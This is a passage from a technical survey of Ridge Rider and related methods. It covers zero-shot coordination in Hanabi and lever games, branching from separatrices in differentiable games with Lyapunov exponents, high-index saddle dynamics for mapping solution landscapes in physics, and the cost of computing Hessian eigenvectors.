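Treutlein and colleagues solve the problem formally by adding a shared rule for ranking equally good policies, which they implement with a randomly initialised network and an agreed seed. They prove this is optimal when players lack common labels, but argue that it misses the purpose because an agreed seed is itself an arbitrary convention. They suggest a stricter problem in which designers may share high-level ideas but not seeds, parameters or code. By that standard, Ridge Rider's list of fingerprints is acceptable only if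 different designers can reproduce it from a general description.

### Learning the symmetries, or avoiding the need for them

Later methods also try to do without a list of symmetries, and researchers have tested them on harder games, mainly Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must use limited hints. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) train several teams by self-play, then learn relabellings of observations and actions that turn one good team into another. They use these relabellings in Other-Play. The relabellings include the game's exact symmetries but can also connect conventions that no exact symmetry connects.

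| Training method in Hanabi | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Other-Play with all 120 known symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-Play with 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |

Learned relabellings did far better than the exact symmetries. Much of the failure of strangers to coordinate in Hanabi therefore comes from conventions that differ in more than their labels. This is a problem for the idea behind Ridge Rider's test, because these looser relationships between conventions, unlike exact symmetries, don't guarantee repeated curvature. Ridge Rider's cross-play comparison could still detect the failure, but nobody appears to have tried it on Hanabi.

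The gain was less convincing in Overcooked V2, a kitchen game. Cross-play scores rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play scores fell from 162 to 28, so the agents became more compatible largely by losing most of the score that a team trained together could achieve.

A simpler approach is to reward randomness more strongly during training. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for tabular policies and exact gradients, a large enough entropy bonus leads every run to the same policy, which respects all the symmetries. After training, each player switches to its most likely action. In Hanabi, an ordinary algorithm with an entropy weight of 0.05 achieved nearly perfect cross-play between seeds and beat the earlier specialised methods. The score of 4.02 in the table is therefore a weak baseline for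 judging more complicated methods.

Whether this works depends on how well the safe action does against a random partner. In one of Forkel and colleagues' examples, two actions give a reward of 2 if both players choose the same one and −2 if they choose different ones, and a third, safe action gives 1 whatever the partner does. Against a partner who chooses at random, the safe action still gives 1 and each of the others averages 1/3, so a high entropy bonus leads to the safe action.

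In the ten-lever game, the same method gives the worst result. With an almost random partner, the levers that pay 1 are the best choice, so all seven become slightly more likely than the others. Players who then switch to the most likely action choose at random among those seven, for an expected return of 1/7. Ridge Rider does better because it follows the direction towards the 0.6 lever as a separate branch, even though that lever is a worse choice with a nearly random partner. Forkel and colleagues themselves report that high entropy led to poor policies in another small game and in Yokai, a cooperative memory game.

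### How much strangers have to share

A method for coordinating with strangers should work even when two designers implement it differently. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested Other-Play this way in Yokai. They varied details such as the network type and learning-rate schedule, and kept the 11 of 22 implementations that learned to play well. Pairs of agents from the same implementation but different seeds averaged 4.89, and pairs from different implementations averaged 4.85.

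The result supports Other-Play but doesn't carry over to Ridge Rider, which depends on details that Other-Play doesn't use. Designers would have to choose the scale of the parameters, the entropy weight at the start, the stopping rule and the number of fingerprints. A different entropy weight combined with a short list of fingerprints can remove the right lever from the search, as the uniform starting policy shows.

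Agents built on language models also share the meanings of words, which the lever game deliberately excludes. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave such agents a choice between a lever that paid 1.01 and one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably used the payoffs, while Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six runs. Either rule would work if everyone used it, but mixing them produced low cross-play scores. Curvature computed from payoffs alone cannot predict which description a partner will notice.

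The same researchers also tested a game in which one player could signal an animal to the other with a light, or pay to reveal it and secure a total return of 5. Gemini 3 Pro used a lit light to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. A short written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions made the agents consistently choose the safe return of 5, the equivalent of the 0.6 lever. In games where partners could establish a convention as they played, the same instruction made them too cautious.

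If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, there would be no safe option to find. The nine negative eigenvalues would all equal −0.01, and no strategy would match with a stranger more than one time in ten. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which two agents must pick the same card without explicit communication. It lets each agent read what the other is paying attention to, which gives strangers a signal they can observe when they meet.

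## What replaces the saddle point when learners have different objectives?

The players in the lever game share every payoff, so one loss covers both. When each learner has its own loss, there may be no saddle point to branch from. Lorraine and colleagues extended Ridge Rider to this case. Their method, Generalized Ridge Rider, starts at a point where nearby training runs separate quickly, whether or not that point is a saddle.

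### Why training can go round in circles

Suppose player A controls x and minimises xy, while player B controls y and minimises −xy. If both use gradient descent at the same time, each step changes x by −αy and y by αx. The game Hessian contains the derivatives of the two players' slopes:

| | Change with x | Change with y |
|---|---|---|
| **Slope of A's loss along x** | 0 | 1 |
| **Slope of B's loss along y** | −1 | 0 |

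With a single loss, the two off-diagonal entries would be the same second derivative, so the matrix would be symmetric and its eigenvalues real. Here the entries come from different losses and have opposite signs. The eigenvalues are i and −i, so there is no real direction that the matrix only rescales. Each step moves the players at right angles to the line from the origin. With a step size of 0.1, the players circle the origin about one and a half times in 100 steps and end up 64% further from it.

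*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) splits the game Hessian into a symmetric part, which acts like the Hessian of a shared loss, and an antisymmetric part, which produces rotation. In this example the game Hessian is entirely antisymmetric.

Ridge Rider cannot follow a complex eigenvector, because the parameters are real numbers. *Using Bifurcations for Diversity in Differentiable Games*, an earlier workshop paper by Lorraine, Parker-Holder and colleagues, handled this by moving along a real direction in the plane of rotation. This does not determine where to start.

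### A boundary with no saddle on it

Lorraine and colleagues use "bifurcation" for a place where a small change in the starting parameters leads to a very different outcome. Textbooks usually reserve the term for a change in a system's behaviour when a coefficient passes a critical value. A separatrix is the boundary between regions of starting points with different outcomes. In the first two-parameter example, the separatrix is the line y = 0, and the saddle lies on it.

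In a game, the separatrix can be a closed loop. Take the losses

L_A = ½x² + xy − ¼x⁴ − ½x²y²

L_B = ½y² − xy − ¼y⁴ − ½x²y².

With very small steps, the players circle the origin at a constant rate while their distance r from it changes at the rate r³ − r. They spiral into the origin if they start within a distance of 1 from it, and spiral outwards if they start further away. The circle of radius 1 is therefore a separatrix, but no point on it is stationary.

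Ridge Rider's method for finding a starting point fails here. The length of the combined gradient increases steadily with distance from the origin, so minimising it always leads to the origin. The eigenvalues there, 1 + i and 1 − i, have positive real parts, so runs that start a small step away in any direction spiral back to the same solution.

This loop is related to a Hopf bifurcation. Replacing the coefficient ½ of x² and y² with ½μ gives the loop radius √μ and the origin eigenvalues μ ± i. As μ falls to zero, the loop shrinks onto the origin, which then stops attracting nearby runs. In textbooks, this change at μ = 0 is the Hopf bifurcation, and it happens at a stationary point. Lorraine and colleagues instead use the term for the boundary itself when they write that Hopf bifurcations need not be near stationary points. *Hyperbolic periodic orbits in nongradient systems and small-noise-induced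 metastable transitions* (2016) also considers separatrices that contain either a saddle or a periodic orbit.

### Measuring how fast runs separate

To find such boundaries, Generalized Ridge Rider measures how fast two nearby runs move apart. Let ω₀ be the starting parameters of all players, and let d be a small displacement, scaled to length 1. The Jacobian J of an optimiser step is the matrix that turns a displacement before the step into the displacement after it. For simultaneous gradient descent, J = I − αĤ, where Ĥ is the game Hessian. The truncated Lyapunov exponent over k steps is

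λₖ(ω₀, d) = (1/k) Σ log |Jⱼd|²,

where the sum runs over the Jacobians J₀ to Jₖ₋₁ of the k steps. This version follows Lorraine (2023), in *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning*, a thesis that corrects the number of terms in the original formula.

At a saddle of a single loss, the one-step exponent along an eigenvector with curvature λ is 2 log(1 − αλ). When the step size α is small, runs therefore separate fastest along the eigenvector with the most negative curvature, which is the first direction Ridge Rider follows.

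The ordinary Lyapunov exponent is the limit of the truncated exponent as the number of steps goes to infinity. It has the same value throughout a basin of attraction, because the steps near the final solution dominate the average. Its gradient is therefore zero there and can't guide a search towards the boundary. The truncated exponent varies within a basin, so Generalized Ridge Rider picks the direction d with the largest truncated exponent and increases that exponent by gradient ascent on ω₀.

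The number of steps affects where this search ends. For the single loss ¼y⁴ − ½y² + 0.1y with a step size of 0.1, the boundary between the two basins is at y ≈ 0.101. The one-step exponent is highest at y = 0, where the curvature is most negative, the ten-step exponent near 0.04, and the fifty-step exponent near 0.10. Longer runs locate the boundary better, but Lorraine warns that they also make the gradients too sharp to be useful. In a two-parameter version of the prisoner's dilemma, an exponent computed over a moderate number of steps, such as ten, revealed the boundary, but a one-step exponent did not.

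The formula applies every Jacobian to the original d, although the displacement changes direction as training proceeds. This matters more in games than for a single loss. Suppose each step doubles a displacement along x and turns it onto y, and halves a displacement along y and turns it onto x. Any displacement returns to its original length after two steps, but the formula gives an exponent of log 4, or about 1.39, for the x direction. Choosing the best direction afresh at each step, which gave the clearest pictures in the researchers' tests, also gives 1.39. Multiplying the Jacobians together before measuring the length would avoid the error.

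### Separating in several directions at once

A large exponent guarantees rapid separation in only one direction. To get more branches from one starting point, Lorraine and colleagues tried maximising either the sum or the minimum of the exponents in n perpendicular directions. Suppose one starting point has exponents of 2.0 and −0.1, and another has 0.8 and 0.8. Maximising the sum selects the first point, even though runs displaced in its second direction come back together. Maximising the minimum selects the second point, where runs separate in both directions.

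The same thing happened in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with ten directions. Maximising the sum led to a point where runs separated extremely fast in some directions and slowly converged in others. Maximising the minimum led to a point where all ten eigenvalues of J were larger than 1, so runs separated in every direction.

However, the printed formula for the minimum does not guarantee this, because it allows any set of perpendicular directions. For example, if one step doubles x and halves y, displacements along both diagonals grow by a factor of about 1.46, even though a displacement along y shrinks. The experiments avoid this problem by using the n largest eigenvalues.

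### From the starting point to separate solutions

From its starting point, the method branches both ways along each chosen direction, as Ridge Rider does. Each copy of the parameters has to move far enough to cross the boundary, but a very long step could skip over interesting regions. Lorraine and colleagues tried taking either a single step or a series of small steps, similar to riding a ridge while it leads downhill. The series ends when the direction no longer agrees with the combined gradient.

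An ordinary optimiser then trains each copy, and the choice of optimiser can determine which solutions it can reach. One test game mixes the two-parameter prisoner's dilemma with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. It has one solution where both players cooperate and another where both choose at random. Simultaneous gradient descent finds only the first, because the eigenvalues at the second are imaginary and the players spiral away from it.

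In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues describe LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) as taking into account how a player's actions influence the other players' updates. With LOLA, branching from a starting point found using the exponent reached both solutions, although there was no saddle near the boundary.

The boundaries depend on the optimiser because J does. In the game with the circular separatrix, increasing the step size from very small to 0.1 shrinks the circle's radius from 1 to about 0.975. With very large steps, the players in the mixed game circle the random solution instead of settling at it, which makes the method hard to apply.

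If training ends where J still has eigenvalues larger than 1 in size, nearby runs continue to separate and the method can branch again.

### Two outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting is always better for the individual, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the iterated version they play repeatedly, so a player can respond to what happened in the previous round. Each policy has five parameters, which set the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The loss is 2 if both players always defect and 1 if both always cooperate, as happens when both use tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

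With ten parameters in total, there are ten eigenvectors and at most 20 branches, so the researchers compared the method with 20 random starts.

| Search | Lowest loss for player 1 | Highest loss for player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned start and branching, then plain gradients | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| Tuned start and branching, then LOLA | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 20 random starts with plain gradients | 1.997 | 1.998 |
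| 20 random starts with LOLA | 1.000 | 1.396 |
| Branching at one untuned random start | 2.000 | 2.000 |

Generalized Ridge Rider found both outcomes with either optimiser. Random starts with plain gradients found only defection, and random starts with LOLA gave losses from 1.0 to 1.4. Every branch from the untuned start led to defection, which suggests the starting point matters, although the researchers tried only one untuned start.

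The Lyapunov exponent may not be needed in this game, since branching from a saddle with high entropy also gave losses of 1.000 and 2.000 in the workshop paper. A simpler search also finds both outcomes, as 20 random starts with plain gradients find defection and another 20 with LOLA find cooperation. Branching has the advantage of finding both from one start with one optimiser. The case for the exponent is stronger in the mixed game, where minimising the gradient doesn't lead to a useful start.

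The range of losses also captures only part of the variety among solutions. Player 1's probability of cooperating after mutual defection ranged from 0 to 0.947 across the random LOLA runs, but only from 0.005 to 0.103 across the branches trained with LOLA. Players who nearly always cooperate rarely reach mutual defection, so this difference hardly affects their loss, but it could matter against a new partner.

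### Does a larger exponent give better GAN ensembles?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that produces artificial data and a discriminator that tries to distinguish this data from real data. GANs often learn to produce only some of the kinds of data in their training set, so an ensemble of different GANs could cover more of them.

Lorraine and colleagues trained GANs on data from several separate clusters. For each combination of initial parameter scale and step size, they measured the largest ten-step exponent at the start, branched in the top five directions and trained the five resulting GANs. A higher log-probability means a better ensemble. The table gives averages over ten random restarts.

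| Initial scale | Step size | Largest exponent | Log-probability of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.571 | −10,846 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6.485 | −13,691 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.952 | −16,342 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.849 | −12,321 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.053 | −46,659 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −0.012 | −23,459 |

The rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.77, but with only six settings it would have to be about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. For each step size, the initial scale with the largest exponent produced the best ensemble. This pattern does not hold across step sizes, since the ensemble in the fourth row was better than the one in the second row despite a much smaller exponent.

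The initial scale could also explain the correlation, because it affects both how well a GAN trains and how fast nearby runs separate. The experiment did not include ensembles of five GANs from ordinary random starts at the same scale, so it does not establish that branching made the ensembles better. The best ensemble did beat its best single member, which scored −12,861, so its members probably learned different parts of the data, but GANs from ordinary random starts might have done the same.

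Measuring the exponent took fewer than 1,000 evaluations of both players' gradients, compared with about 50,000 to train an ensemble. If the correlation holds up, the exponent could be used to screen settings with little compute. The researchers only measured the exponent here and did not search for a start that maximised it. The original paper concludes that a large exponent aligns with the best places to branch, but Lorraine softens this to "may align" in the thesis. The thesis also lists scaling to GANs as a challenge, especially when optimising the exponent.

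### Are saddles enough for a single loss?

Lorraine and colleagues write that saddles are the only relevant class of bifurcation with a single loss. This is nearly right for gradient descent with extremely small steps. The loss falls everywhere except at stationary points, so a run can never return to a point it has left, which rules out closed loops like the circle in the game above.

*Poincaré and logarithmic Sobolev inequalities by decomposition of the energy landscape* (2012) describes the boundaries in this case. Each starting point leads to exactly one stationary point. In a space of n parameters, the starting points that lead to a stationary point with k negative eigenvalues form a set of dimension n − k. Those that lead to a minimum therefore fill whole regions, and those that lead to a saddle with one negative eigenvalue form surfaces that can separate these regions.

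*Spectral Koopman Method for Identifying Stability Boundary* (2023) gives a related result for more general systems. If a system has at least two stable points and every path on the boundary of a basin ends at a stationary point, that boundary must contain a saddle of index 1. Games can violate the second condition because a path may end in a loop. *Calculating Domain of Attraction Boundary of Power Systems* (2026) accounts for such loops by including unstable periodic orbits as well as unstable stationary points when it constructs boundaries.

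Even for a single loss, the claim needs three qualifications. One is that every point on a separatrix is a bifurcation under the researchers' definition, because a small push to either side changes the outcome. The thesis therefore changes "saddle points" to "saddle points (and their separatrix)".

The second qualification is that the 2012 result assumes no stationary point has a zero eigenvalue, but the minima of neural networks often form continuous valleys with flat directions. A small change in the starting point can then move the solution along a valley without crossing any boundary. Solutions far enough apart in the same valley might be quite different, and a search that branches only at saddles would not look for them by following the valley.

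The third is that real training uses steps of finite size, which can produce loops even with a single loss. An example in the paper's appendix repeatedly replaces x with x + r + x². This is gradient descent with a step size of 1 on the loss −rx − x³/3. For r = −1.2, the loss has a minimum at about −1.10, but runs that start nearby end up alternating between −0.55 and −1.45. Smaller steps would reach the minimum.

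## How do computational physicists map solutions from high-index saddles?

Physicists look for saddles as well as minima because a material typically crosses a saddle when it switches between two stable states. The stable states are minima of the material's energy, which plays the role of the loss. The saddle between them typically has index 1 (a single negative eigenvalue), and its height sets the energy barrier. Yin, Yu and Zhang (2020), in *Searching the Solution Landscape by Generalized High-Index Saddle Dynamics*, define the solution landscape as a map of all the stationary points and the connections between them.

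The two-variable loss used earlier to illustrate Ridge Rider, −x² − ½y² + ¼(x⁴ + y⁴), has a solution landscape with nine points and 12 connections. The origin is a maximum, with index 2. There are four saddles of index 1, at (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1), and four minima, at (±1.41, ±1). The maximum connects to every saddle, and each saddle connects to two minima.

### Making a saddle attract the search

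Unlike gradient descent, high-index saddle dynamics can settle at a saddle. It reverses the gradient along k chosen directions, so the search climbs along those and descends along all the others. If v₁ to vₖ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, the parameters θ follow

dθ/dt = −(I − 2 Σⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ) ∇L(θ).

Suppose the tracked vectors are the eigenvectors with the k lowest eigenvalues. Near a stationary point, a displacement aᵢ changes at the rate λᵢaᵢ along a tracked eigenvector and −λᵢaᵢ along any other. It therefore shrinks if λᵢ is negative for a tracked eigenvector or positive for any other, so the search is stable only at a point with exactly k negative eigenvalues. Yin and colleagues prove this assuming that no eigenvalue is zero and the k tracked eigenvalues all differ.

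The tracked vectors must turn as the Hessian H changes. They follow

dvᵢ/dt = −(I − vᵢvᵢᵀ − 2 Σⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ) Hvᵢ,

where the sum runs over the vectors before vᵢ. The term −Hvᵢ turns vᵢ towards lower curvature. The term with vᵢvᵢᵀ keeps its length at 1, and the sum keeps it at right angles to the earlier vectors, so that v₂ finds the second-lowest eigenvalue instead of the lowest one again. The equation needs only Hessian-vector products, which a program can estimate from the difference between two nearby gradients. With k = 0, the method is ordinary gradient descent.

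### Searching down and searching up

A downward search starts at a saddle of index m and looks for a stationary point with a lower index k. It usually tracks the k eigenvectors with the most negative curvature and pushes the parameters slightly in both directions along the next eigenvector. Repeating this from each new saddle eventually leads to minima.

In the two-variable example, a downward search from the origin with k = 1 tracks x, pushes along y, and descends to (0, 1) or (0, −1). A rounding error in x, which grew at each step of gradient descent, now shrinks to 0.8 times its size at each step. From each saddle, gradient descent in both directions along x then leads to two minima.

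This search finds all four minima but misses the saddles at (±1.41, 0). Near the origin, the lowest curvature is always along x. If the program recomputes the lowest eigenvector accurately at each step, a search pushed along x climbs back toward the origin.

An upward search can find these saddles. It starts at a known stationary point and also tracks the eigenvectors with the smallest positive eigenvalues, climbing along them. At the minimum (1.41, 1), the curvature is 4 along x and 2 along y, so the search tracks y. A push towards smaller y leads up to the saddle at (1.41, 0), and tracking both directions from there leads to the maximum. A push towards larger y fails because the loss rises without limit on that side.

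In *Construction of a Pathway Map on a Complicated Energy Landscape*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2021) applied both searches to a liquid crystal in a square box. An upward search from a minimum passed through four saddles and reached one of index 6. Downward searches from that saddle found 89 stationary points, or 17 types when mirror images and rotations count as one. Earlier numerical studies of the same model had missed several of these types.

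### A liquid crystal in a hexagon

*Solution landscapes of nematic liquid crystals confined on a hexagon* (Han, Yin and colleagues, 2020) describes a case small enough to follow in full. A nematic liquid crystal is a fluid whose molecules tend to line up. Molecules at the boundary must lie parallel to the edges of the hexagon, which point in different directions, so every state has defects where the alignment breaks down. On the grid used in the study, each state has about 14,700 free variables.

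The number of stationary points depends on λ², a parameter proportional to the hexagon's area. When λ² is 70, the most symmetric state, called Ring, has index 2. Downward searches from it lead to three saddles of index 1 and then to three minima. When λ² is 150, there are 17 stationary points of six types.

| Type of state | Index | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| T135 | 3 | 2 |
| T | 2 | 2 |
| Ring | 2 | 1 |
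| BD | 2 | 3 |
| M | 1 | 6 |
| P | 0 | 3 |

Building this map took 46 minutes of computing time on a laptop. The T and T135 states are new at this size and don't branch off from any of the older states. A downward search from Ring can't reach them because it finds only stationary points with an index below 2. This limitation matters at larger sizes, where T becomes stable. When λ² is 600, the two T states are among 11 minima.

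Morse theory, which relates a function's stationary points to the shape of the space it is defined on, provides a partial check on such a list. If no stationary point has a zero eigenvalue and the energy rises in every direction far from the centre, the number of points with an even index minus the number with an odd index must be 1. Here nine have an even index and eight have an odd index, so the list passes. But it would also pass without the T and T135 states, because they add two points to each count.

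The largest hexagon also shows that symmetry alone doesn't determine where to start. Ring still has index 2, but two other states, with indices 8 and 14, keep every symmetry of the hexagon too. All three would fit Ridge Rider's definition of a maximally invariant saddle. Han and colleagues use the index-14 state as the starting point for its family.

### How this differs from Ridge Rider

Both methods compute eigenvectors with negative curvature, but they use them differently.

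| | Ridge Rider | High-index saddle dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| What a path follows | One eigenvector, updated at each step | The gradient, reversed along k tracked eigenvectors |
| Where a path ends | Where a stopping rule applies, often between stationary points | At a stationary point with index k |
| What the search records | Solutions and the routes to them | All the stationary points it finds, including saddles, and their connections |
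| Whether it can climb | No | Yes, with an upward search |

Recording stationary points makes it easier to handle duplicates. Ridge Rider's search of the two-variable example found each minimum twice, under different fingerprints. A map stores each minimum once and adds a second connection to it. For a neural network, the program would also need to recognise different solutions that compute the same function. With six tanh hidden units, exchanging units and flipping their signs can turn one solution into 46,080 equivalent copies.

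Ridge Rider has the advantage of not needing stationary points. The two-node decision tree has none, so high-index saddle dynamics would find nothing there, yet Ridge Rider gets its best results on decision trees.

### What the completeness theorem proves

The original dynamics is reliable only near its target. *Improved High-Index Saddle Dynamics for Finding Saddle Points and Solution Landscape* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-variable example in which an upward search from a minimum can't reach the saddle between two minima. The search fails because of two points where both curvatures equal 1/3, which leaves the lowest eigenvector undefined.

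Their improved version starts as plain gradient ascent or descent and gradually changes into the saddle dynamics:

dθ/dt = (−αR ± (1 − α)I) ∇L(θ), with R = I − 2 Σⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ.

The weight α rises from near 0 to 1. The plus sign applies to upward searches. In the example, the improved search gets past the obstacle and reaches the saddle. It also finds connections that the original method missed among the arrangements of four attracting particles.

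The researchers prove that a chain of paths of the improved dynamics connects any two stationary points. The proof first shows that a downhill gradient path leads from every stationary point to some minimum, and that a chain of index-1 saddles links all the minima. It then shows that the improved dynamics can follow each of these links. The theorem assumes that:

- no stationary point has a zero eigenvalue;
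- the paths leaving one stationary point and those arriving at another cross cleanly, which rules out gradient paths between saddles of equal index;
- for any value of the loss, the points at or below it form a closed and bounded set;
- the Hessian's eigenvalues at each saddle are all different.

In theory, a search could therefore find every stationary point if there are finitely many. But the theorem doesn't limit how many attempts this takes, and it gives no way to tell when the map is complete. The published procedure stops when it finds no new points.

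The assumptions also exclude many symmetric problems. The hexagon's Ring, T and T135 states have repeated negative eigenvalues, so the theorem doesn't cover that map. The small network loss ½(uv − 1)² violates two other assumptions, because its minima form a continuous curve that extends to infinity.

### Automating the search

Researchers have often built these maps by setting up a separate search for each connection. *SaddleScape V1.0* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a Python package, released that January, that automates the downward searches. It looks for a high-index saddle, then explores downwards breadth-first, checking whether each point it finds is new. Users have to start upward searches themselves by choosing a known point and a push to apply to it.

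The package pushes the parameters in random downhill directions and can try every choice of tracked eigenvectors. Trying them all can take a lot of computation, since a search from index 14 to index 7 has 3,432 possible choices. Breadth-first order determines only when the program explores each point, and a finite number of random pushes can still miss a connection. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that this order guarantees finding all the connected saddles one index lower before moving on.

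The package also handles systems without a single loss, such as the games in the previous section, but it searches only for stationary points, so it would miss a boundary like the circular separatrix. The stability theorem of Yin, Yu and Zhang assumes real eigenvalues, so it doesn't cover stationary points that nearby runs circle around.

### Continuous families of saddles in neural networks

In neural networks, saddles can form continuous families with flat directions, as minima do. *Convergence of High-Index Saddle Dynamics for Degenerate Saddle Points on Critical Manifolds* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, February 2026) proves that the original dynamics can still converge to such a family. Suppose each saddle in the family has s negative eigenvalues and m zero ones, and the zero ones all correspond to directions along the family. If the search starts close enough and uses accurate eigenvectors,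 its distance from the family shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. This holds for any k from s to s + m. Near the family, the gradient has almost no component along the flat directions, so reversing that component makes little difference.

The result is local, so it doesn't extend the completeness theorem to neural networks. Upward searches could also take a lot of computation. The two-layer linear network that Kühn and Rosenow studied has 400 zero eigenvalues, so a search that tracks the lowest eigenvectors would need at least 401 of them to climb from a minimum along the lowest positive curvature. Luo and colleagues cite a newer variant that filters out the flat directions.

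They tested their theorem on a network with six tanh units and 18 parameters, trained on 15 data points. They constructed a family of saddles by splitting neurons, which means replacing a neuron with copies that share its output weight. Each saddle had five negative, five zero and eight positive eigenvalues. The search started near one of these saddles and converged for every k from 5 to 10. The fastest version, which used momentum, took about 5,000 steps to reduce the gradient to 10⁻¹⁵. Because the starting point was near a known saddle, the experiment did not test whether the search can find new solutions.

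Two other variants address practical problems in network training. *Accelerated high-index saddle dynamics method for searching high-index saddle points* (Luo, Zheng and Zhang, 2023) adds momentum to speed up convergence when some curvatures are much larger than others. *A Stochastic Algorithm for Searching Saddle Points with Convergence Guarantee* (Shi, Zhang and Du, 2025) uses noisy estimates of the gradient and Hessian, such as those from batches of data, and proves that the search converges with high probability if it starts close enough to a saddle. Both papers include a neural network loss among their tests, but nobody appears to have used the method to map the solutions of a network of practical size.

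## What does the curvature computation cost?

Ridge Rider and high-index saddle dynamics both need eigenvectors of the Hessian, updated after every step. For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has 10¹² entries and takes up 4 terabytes in single precision. The number of operations needed to find all its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and here it is several times 10¹⁸. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, even 10¹⁸ operations take nearly three hours, so a ride of 2,000 steps would take at least 230 days.

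For small models, the full calculation takes little time and memory. The deepest trees in the main reinforcement learning test have at most 1,023 decision nodes, so the Hessian fits in 4 megabytes. Huang and colleagues timed the full decomposition at 10 seconds on a network with 4,611 parameters. On the same network, an iterative method that never forms the matrix took 39 seconds to find 64 eigenvectors.

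### Multiplying by a matrix without storing it

Iterative methods only need to multiply the Hessian H by a vector v. Automatic differentiation does this by computing the gradient, taking its inner product with v, and differentiating the resulting number with respect to the parameters. This gives Hv, and the memory required grows in proportion to the number of parameters instead of its square.

A program can also compare the gradients at two nearby points:

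Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)) / 2ε.

Take the two-variable loss −x² − ½y² + ¼(x⁴ + y⁴) at the point (0.5, 0), with v pointing along x and ε = 0.1. The slopes along x are −0.984 at x = 0.6 and −0.736 at x = 0.4, so the formula gives −1.24. The true curvature is −1.25.

A smaller ε reduces this error but makes rounding errors worse, because the program subtracts two nearly equal gradients. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) estimates that the best ε gives errors of around 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training language models, the errors are around 10⁻², almost as large as the steepest curvature in the lever game (−0.0127).

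With this formula, each product takes two gradient evaluations. One product gives curvature information for only one direction, so the total computation depends on how many products the search requires.

### From products to eigenvectors

In power iteration, each multiplication by I − αH increases the ratio of the first component to the second by a factor of only (1 − αλ₁)/(1 − αλ₂), which is close to 1 when the curvatures λ₁ and λ₂ are close.

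Lanczos iteration uses the products more efficiently. It makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones and, after m products, summarises the Hessian in an m × m matrix that is easy to decompose. The table shows roughly how many products each method needs to reduce the error in the eigenvector to about 0.001 when the most negative curvature is −1 and the largest positive curvature is 20. For power iteration, α is 0.1 and the first two components start equal. The figures for Lanczos iteration come from a standard convergence bound, assuming that the starting vector's overlap with the wanted eigenvector is 0.001, which is typical of a random vector in a million dimensions.

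| Second curvature | Eigengap | Power iteration | Lanczos iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 760 products | 110 products |
| −0.99 | 0.01 | 7,600 products | 330 products |

Lanczos iteration has two weaknesses that matter at a symmetric saddle. In exact arithmetic, a single starting vector yields only one direction for each repeated eigenvalue, even though several independent directions share it. In practice, rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular and produce "ghost" copies of eigenvalues already found. A search that treats repeated curvature as a sign of symmetry could therefore miss real repetitions and report false ones. Making the vectors perpendicular again prevents ghosts, but the program has to store the earlier vectors.

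Huang and colleagues use LOBPCG (locally optimal block preconditioned conjugate gradient), which improves a block of k vectors at once to find the k perpendicular directions e with the lowest curvature eᵀHe/eᵀe. In each round, it combines the current vectors, their residuals and the directions from the previous round. Because it works with a block, it can find several eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue.

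All three methods first find the eigenvalues at the ends of the spectrum. To reach the thirtieth most negative eigenvalue, a program normally has to find the 29 below it. Parker-Holder and colleagues say that Ridge Rider needs better ways to compute eigenvectors far from the ends, among other improvements, before it can handle harder problems.

Their own update can track an eigenvector in the interior of the spectrum, but its speed depends on the square of the eigengap. With the curvatures in the first row of the table, reducing the component along the neighbouring eigenvector a thousandfold would take well over 100,000 updates, because the eigenvalues at the far end of the spectrum limit the learning rate. The update is practical only because the old eigenvector is still close to the new one after a short step.

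### The price of a whole search

Parker-Holder and colleagues trained a network of about 100,000 parameters to recognize the handwritten digits in MNIST. In the run that reached 98% accuracy, they used 236 eigenvector updates for every parameter step. Each update needs about two products, one to compute He and one to differentiate the error. The first guess at the new eigenvalue needs two more products. A step therefore takes about 474 products, or roughly 950 gradients, whereas a step of gradient descent takes one gradient.

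Suppose a search follows three eigenvectors in both directions at each branching point and branches twice. It makes 6 first rides and 36 second rides. If each ride lasts 2,000 steps, the total is

42 × 2,000 × 474 ≈ 40 million products,

or about 80 million gradients. If ordinary training also takes 2,000 steps, the same budget pays for about 40,000 restarts. The search gets 36 routes for this, some of which may end at the same solution. A third level of branching would raise the bill to about 245,000 restarts.

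Almost all of the computation goes into following the eigenvectors. The search has only seven branching points, and finding the directions there takes a few thousand products in total.

Fewer updates per step would reduce the computation. In their experiment on the order in which networks learn the digits, Parker-Holder and colleagues used a single update per step, which requires about four products. But their steps were about eleven times shorter, so covering the same distance would take more of them. On that basis, the 42 rides would take about as much computation as 3,800 restarts.

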